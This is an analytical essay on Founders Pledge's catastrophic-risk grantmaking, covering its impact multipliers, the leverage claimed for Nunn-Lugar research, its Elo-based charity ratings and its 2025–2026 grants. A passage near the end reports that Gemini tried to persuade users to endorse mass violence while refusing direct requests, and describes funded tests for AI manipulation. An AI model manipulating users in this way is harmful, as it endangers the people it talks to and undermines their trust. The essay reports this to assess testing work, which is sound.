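Nunn-Lugar's supporters worried mostly about theft, smuggling and loss of control. By Ruhl's severity multiplier, an all-out war is 10,000 times as harmful as an act of nuclear terrorism. The programme may still have made a large war less likely, because Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited some of the world's largest arsenals. But that benefit depends on how dangerous those arsenals would otherwise have been, which the figure of 75 warheads per million dollars doesn't measure.

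Public money also has other uses. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates this with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. Ignoring the government's costs gives $5 per life saved, and counting everyone's costs equally gives $10. GiveWell now counts only the charity's $5,000 but subtracts the 250 lives, which gives about $6.67.

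The same correction applies to Nunn-Lugar, which drew on the defence budget. A fuller version of Ruhl's sum is

gain per dollar = credit × (public money ÷ grant) × (value in new use − value in old use)

where the values compare a public dollar with a dollar that the donor spends directly. Ruhl's 50 is the full gain only if the last bracket equals 1. If a public dollar does half as much good as the donor's in its new use and a quarter as much in its old one, the bracket is 0.25 and the gain falls to 12.5. If the new use is much better than anything the donor could buy directly, the gain could exceed 50.

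### Who is leveraging whom?

GiveWell used to be more sceptical. Its *Leverage in charity* (2011) advised donors not to take such claims at face value. For example, a charity could ask 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others gave, and tell each of them that their dollar had moved $50 million. When a donor's $1 appears to unlock $9 from another funder, that funder might well have paid the donor's $1 too. GiveWell thought that the higher the claimed leverage, the more likely it was that someone else was leveraging the donor.

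On this view, a ratio of several hundred public dollars to one private dollar should worry Ruhl. A government willing to spend $5 billion could easily have paid for a $10 million research programme. But it might not have done so in time. The White House did little to support the law, and Carter's team had finished its study by the time the senators needed it. The objection is stronger against a grant for research that an agency already plans to commission.

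GiveWell later began subtracting the value of what governments would otherwise have done with their money, because it thought this best reflected what a charity achieves. In 2017 the change made one deworming charity look twice as cost-effective as it did when GiveWell counted all costs equally. It made the Against Malaria Foundation look 20% less cost-effective, because the foundation's money probably displaced some other funding. GiveWell said these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis.

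None of them comes near 50, but the comparison is not entirely fair to Ruhl, because these charities share the costs of health programmes with governments and drug companies, while a successful change in the law can redirect far more money. GiveWell also said its model leaves out cases where a charity proves that something works and governments later adopt it. The gap shows how much of Ruhl's figure depends on policy change, where credit is hardest to measure.

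### When officials already care

Founders Pledge prefers neglected work, but a grant can influence policy only if officials will listen. James Acton told Ruhl that US Strategic Command's interest in right-of-boom work was a reason for outsiders to do it too, because changing policy is much harder when the government isn't thinking about the issue. Founders Pledge adds that outsiders can correct for secrecy and for the military's focus on fighting a war, and can consider humanity's welfare as well as the American national interest.

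Acton's argument is sound, but if Strategic Command is already doing the work, the topic is less neglected than it appears from the one-in-thirty estimate of philanthropic spending, which weakens the case for the grant. A grantmaker who calls a topic neglected when officials ignore it and promising when they don't could justify funding it either way.

Grantmakers can account for officials' existing interest by estimating how much a grant changes the chance of success. If officials are indifferent, a grant might raise it from 0% to 2%. If they are interested but undecided, it might go from 30% to 60%. If they have nearly made up their minds, it might go from 95% to 97%. Official interest therefore increases a grant's impact only up to a point. Nunn's concern in 1991 made Carter's briefing more useful, but it also made it more likely that some law would have passed without Carter.

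### Global Shield

Global Shield, a nonprofit that lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes, is a more recent test. Six Founders Pledge members and the Fund gave $550,000 to launch it. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* credits Global Shield with driving action in Congress that led RAND, a research institute, to assess existential risks for the Department of Homeland Security. It also credits Global Shield with securing a review of the government's plans for continuing to operate in a crisis.

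The dates contradict the first claim. The U.S. Congress ordered the assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, but Founders Pledge dates its seed funding to October 2023. Other people had campaigned for the law, including the former national security officials who urged Congress in Breaking Defense (2022) to pass it. Global Shield's founders may have helped before they had an organisation, but a later grant cannot have caused that.

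An earlier account, Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, is more careful. It says that Global Shield held a summit in September 2024 on implementing the existing law, and that RAND published its assessment afterwards. The summit may have drawn attention to the work, but the law already required the department to produce the assessment.

The review of continuity plans is a more plausible achievement. According to the earlier account, Global Shield worked with Congress to require it, but neither account names the law or the committee responsible, so the claim is hard for an outsider to check. The idea was also not new. *Senate Report 117-254* shows that the 2022 bill, as it left committee, already required a report on whether such plans were adequate for each catastrophic risk.

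Senate records confirm that Global Shield has access to senators. Its director, Jared Brown, testified to the Senate banking committee in May 2025 about the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in an emergency. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown (2025) asked senators to renew the act and improve planning with companies. Being invited to testify less than two years after its seed grant is a real achievement for Global Shield, but it is not a change in policy.

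Founders Pledge would also have to share the credit for any change. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records two grants totalling $2.32 million over two years. Founders Pledge and its members gave about $0.55 million, or 19% of the combined $2.87 million. Their share of the credit could be larger, because their early money may have kept Global Shield's team together when it faced an urgent funding gap.

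To match Ruhl's figure for Nunn-Lugar, the $550,000 would have to redirect $27.5 million of public money. Founders Pledge does not identify any redirected spending in its accounts. A better continuity plan could still be worth more than $27.5 million in a catastrophe, but only if agencies rewrote their plans and the new ones worked.

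## How are the multipliers applied to pandemics, AI and particular grants?

Ruhl applied the severity, neglect and leverage multipliers to pandemics almost unchanged from his work on nuclear war. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, his guide for Founders Pledge, draws on interviews from mid-2023. In it, he argues that the worst pandemics outweigh many smaller ones combined. Governments and foundations spend billions on health security but neglect the worst cases. He advises donors to fund advocacy that draws on existing public resources, except where a government's interests are unlikely to match their own.

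His main addition is breadth, a preference for measures that work against any pathogen over measures aimed at one, because nobody knows what the next pandemic will be. He also looks for work with early side benefits, because such work can keep broad political support, and avoids work that others could misuse or that would spread dangerous information.

Avoiding misuse is an odd item for a list of multipliers, because it concerns whether a grant does harm rather than how large its effect is. It would fit better in Ruhl's checklist for screening grants.

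Although Ruhl favours right-of-boom work on nuclear war, he tells biosecurity donors that covering the whole range of threats often means prioritising prevention over response. One reason may be his doubt that vaccines and drugs would work in the worst cases. The difference is smaller than it looks, because his suggested grants include protective equipment and early-warning systems, which help once an outbreak has begun.

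Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* uses the multipliers to compare a new vaccine for a known natural virus with germicidal ultraviolet light, which can reduce the spread of disease indoors. The light looks better because it is less tied to one pathogen, more neglected and potentially more useful in the worst cases. The comparison doesn't cover how well the lights work, what they cost or how soon buildings would install them. Founders Pledge treated it as a reason to investigate further, and its researchers wrote a separate report on the science.

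Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommends two charities alongside the guide. SecureBio develops technologies and policies against extreme biological risks. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works on practical tools for making bioscience and biotechnology safer. Founders Pledge also reports a $3 million grant to help launch IBBIS and $150,000 for Blueprint Biosecurity, which tackles technical bottlenecks in pandemic preparedness.

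### The AI guide

Tom Barnes, another Founders Pledge researcher, wrote the organization's 2024 guide to advanced AI. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* lists his four priorities for donors, with a charity for each. The priorities are resilience to disasters (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank), government capacity (the Institute for Law and AI), coordination between major players (the Effective Institutions Project) and technical safety research (FAR.AI).

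Barnes's case for resilience is close to Ruhl's right-of-boom argument. Barnes recommends work that still helps when prevention has failed, such as contingency plans and reliable ways to shut AI systems down. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues that this work is a backup, that it would help against several threats at once, and that donors have neglected it. Ruhl's guides give similar versions of all three reasons.

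Founders Pledge adds that resilience is probably more tractable than prevention, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy ever more powerful systems. This goes further than Ruhl did on nuclear war, where he left open whether prevention or limitation is cheaper. The argument is only half convincing, because a race that makes prevention harder also makes any system that escapes control more capable and harder to contain. The Fund gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI.

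Founders Pledge chose the Effective Institutions Project mainly for its leverage, since the project tries to influence AI companies, governments and other donors. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* includes the project's account of a workshop for funders who planned to give out hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. Redirecting even 1% of $200 million would move $2 million, but Founders Pledge does not estimate how much money the workshop redirected, if any.

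The AI multipliers also depend on a disputed view of the threat. In a comment on Founders Pledge's forum post about the guide, the researcher Matthew Barnett rejected the claim that humanity must align a powerful AI on the first try. He expects the first general systems to be too weak to overpower humanity, leaving many chances to learn from mistakes. If he is right, the case for severity is weaker, but plans for handling incidents could be more useful because people could improve them after each incident.

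### From Petrov points to Elo ratings

Founders Pledge used to score charities that affect the long-term future in "Petrov points", named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. According to its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, a charity earned one point if $1 million made the whole future 0.00000001% more valuable. A $10 million project that made the future 0.001% more valuable would have scored 10,000 points.

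Researchers held long meetings to agree on these scores and had to meet again whenever they wanted to update one. The results were still subjective, and outsiders found the unit hard to understand. Founders Pledge then tried to derive these charities' ratings from numerical multipliers, using a system similar to the climate team's formula, but gave it up because the uncertainties made it too complex to be dependable.

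In 2023 Barnes suggested using Elo ratings, which score chess players by the results of their games. Founders Pledge treats each comparison between two charities as a game. The multipliers determine only which charity wins, and the researcher has to explain and defend the result.

Each new charity starts with a rating, R, of 1000. When charity A meets charity B, the standard Elo formula gives

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

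A's result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its rating then changes:

new R_A = old R_A + 32 × (result − expected score)

B loses as many points as A gains, or gains as many as A loses. Founders Pledge then converts each rating into a final score:

final score = 100 × 10^((R − 1000) ÷ 200)

A rating of 1000 becomes 100, and every further 200 points multiply the final score by 10.

Founders Pledge uses two invented organisations to illustrate the multipliers. BioPSA studies biological risks and briefs the US government on them, and VaccDev develops vaccines. Both prepare for extreme threats, but Founders Pledge favours BioPSA because its work is not tied to particular pathogens and it can influence how the government uses its resources.

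BioPSA starts with a final score of 100 and VaccDev with about 603, which corresponds to a rating of 1156. BioPSA's expected score is 0.29, so winning adds 32 × 0.71, or about 23 points, to its rating. That raises its rating to 1023 and its final score to about 130. VaccDev loses the same number of rating points, so its final score falls to 462.

BioPSA then loses one match and wins two against other organisations, which brings its score to 160. That is still only about a third of the score of VaccDev, the charity it beat, even though the researchers judged BioPSA to be better. Such a gap would make sense in chess, where a weaker player sometimes wins by luck. BioPSA would need three more wins in a row over VaccDev to overtake it, and repeating a comparison on the same evidence adds no information.

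### What a win can show

A win shows which charity the researchers think is better, but not how much better. BioPSA would gain the same 23 points whether it was 1.1 times or 100 times as effective as VaccDev.

Chess ratings can measure the size of a gap because stronger players sometimes lose, and they lose more often to opponents close to their own strength. On Founders Pledge's scale, a charity with ten times another's final score should win 76% of comparisons between them, if there are no ties. For that to be accurate, researchers would have to pick the worse charity about a quarter of the time when the true gap is tenfold. Founders Pledge offers no evidence that they do. Its scale is a convention, which it chose to express the very large differences it expects between charities. Every 200 points multiplies the final score by 10. If it took 400 points instead, the same comparison results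 would turn a tenfold gap into a gap of about 3.2.

This problem gets worse when researchers are consistent. Suppose two charities start with equal scores and one is 10% better. If researchers always recognise this, the better charity wins every match and the gap keeps growing. Its final score is more than 10 times the other's after nine wins and more than 100 times after 30.

With very few matches, the ratings have the opposite fault. One match moves a rating by at most 32 points, so a newcomer's final score after its first match must lie between 69 and 145, which makes even an extraordinary charity look ordinary. Founders Pledge considers it an advantage that a single comparison can produce a rating, although it also says that ratings need several comparisons to be accurate.

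Founders Pledge is considering whether to record results as probabilities, such as a 90% chance that A is better than B. This would stop the gap between their ratings from growing forever, because the ratings would settle where A's expected score is 0.9. But A's final score would then be 81 times B's, even if the researcher was 90% sure that A is better but thought the difference was small. Asking researchers how many times better A is would avoid confusing confidence with the size of the difference, but it would bring back the kind of numbers that the team had found unreliable.

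Elo limits the damage from a bad guess. In a single match, a tenfold error in one multiplier can at most turn a win into a loss, which lowers the rating by 32 points and the final score by about 31%. Double counting also matters less, because it has no effect unless it changes the winner. Karnofsky's warning about long chains of guesses therefore applies less to Elo than to the climate team's formula.

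Founders Pledge also values the system because it is quick, easy to explain and combines the judgements of several researchers. These are good reasons to use it to rank charities. But Founders Pledge also claims that, under certain assumptions, the ratings measure the size of the differences between charities. That requires the pattern of wins and losses to reflect those sizes, as it does in chess. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the real ratings are confidential.

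### The grants of 2025 and 2026

About $930,000 of the $1.67 million the Fund granted in 2025 went to unofficial diplomacy and related work. Besides the nuclear dialogues, Founders Pledge lists $250,000 for CNAS to bring together AI experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Another $200,000 went to INHR for talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and biosecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology received $140,000 to plan further US-China talks, and a joint project of the Brookings and Hoover institutions received $50,000 to brief American officials on existing talks.

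These grants fit the great-power multiplier, and the field's small size supports the claim that it is neglected. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropic funding for unofficial diplomacy involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. The Fund's $930,000 would be between about a quarter and nearly all of that.

Of the grants, Founders Pledge ties the $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war most directly to Ruhl's research. The remaining $350,000 paid for a government placement in AI and biosecurity through the Institute for Progress ($150,000), AI journalism at the Tarbell Center ($100,000) and teaching about AI at the Arms Control Negotiation Academy ($100,000).

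The Fund received $8.25 million in 2025 and still had $7.46 million in early December, most of which Founders Pledge planned to spend in the following quarters. Money was therefore not the main limit on its grantmaking that year, and a new donation might have gone unspent for some time. A neglectedness multiplier for the field doesn't account for that delay.

The Fund's leadership has also changed. Christian Ruhl joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in June 2025, according to his staff profile there. Founders Pledge lists him as co-lead of the Fund for 2025 and part of 2026, but Matt Lerner now leads its catastrophic-risk programme.

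Sammy Martin, a researcher on the programme, describes five AI grants in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). He does not score them by the multipliers, so the last column below is an interpretation of his reasons.

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Closest multipliers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office | Leverage, neglect |
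| Apart Research | $200,000 | A team producing further manipulation tests for the same office | Leverage, neglect |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results | Breadth, leverage |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions | Leverage |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination between about 130 organisations | Breadth, neglect |

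Founders Pledge members contributed $100,000 each to the FAR.AI and Apart grants, and the Fund paid the rest. The Fund's own list gives a slightly lower figure, $295,960, for Future Matters.

The case for FAR.AI and Apart depends on a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over the most advanced AI models. Martin thought the office lacked the capacity to test for manipulation. FAR.AI had also found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when it was made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

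A company changed its product, which is stronger evidence than most policy grants have. The leverage over the EU is less certain. The office might have obtained similar tests later anyway, so much of the grants' value depends on speed, as it did for the research behind Nunn-Lugar.

Together the two grants make up 60% of the $1.16 million that went to the five projects. If the office makes little use of manipulation tests, both grants would lose much of their value, which fits poorly with robust diversification. The argument that manipulation is a severe risk is also weaker than the argument that it is neglected. Martin notes that Google is the only major AI company whose published safety framework formally tracks manipulation. But he mostly expects manipulation to become a serious risk later, as people rely on more capable systems. The other dangers he names, such as AI that helps develop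 biological weapons, have a more direct path to catastrophe.

The EvalEval Coalition created a common format for test results, which the US government's AI testing centre has adopted. Test scores for the same model can differ because testers don't record the conditions, so a shared format could help with almost any AI risk. The $63,000 grant is the smallest of the five.

Martin's other two grants are meant to protect and coordinate existing institutions. He argues that defending Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, costs far less than rebuilding it. That is plausible, but the grant's value depends on how likely the institute is to lose support and how much polling and press coverage can reduce that risk. Future Matters runs groups in which organisations share information and agree on responses. Martin says dozens of organisations duplicated work and gave contradictory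 public messages after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Two other organisations had already handed their coordination groups to Future Matters because they could not sustain them, which is good evidence of a gap in coordination.

None of the five grants is mainly for containing a dangerous AI system after its release, the work that Founders Pledge had called neglected and more tractable than prevention. Future Matters comes closest, because its groups could help organisations respond to an incident. The shift towards testing may reflect the new European powers more than a change in the multipliers. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists policy windows among six factors for judging grants. The others are funding gaps, organisational strength, trusted partners, avoiding harm, and whether the result depends on the grant. Severity and breadth are not among them, perhaps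 because they have already shaped which fields the Fund works in.

Donors can find little outside assessment of these choices. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used to recommend the Fund because it regarded Founders Pledge as an evaluator focused on impact. It now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators it has investigated and chosen to rely on. According to Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the Fund is no longer on its list for this reason, although people can still donate to it through the site. Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities, so the removal is not a negative verdict on the grants. But the "top-rated" label for the Fund in Founders Pledge's biosecurity guide is out of date.
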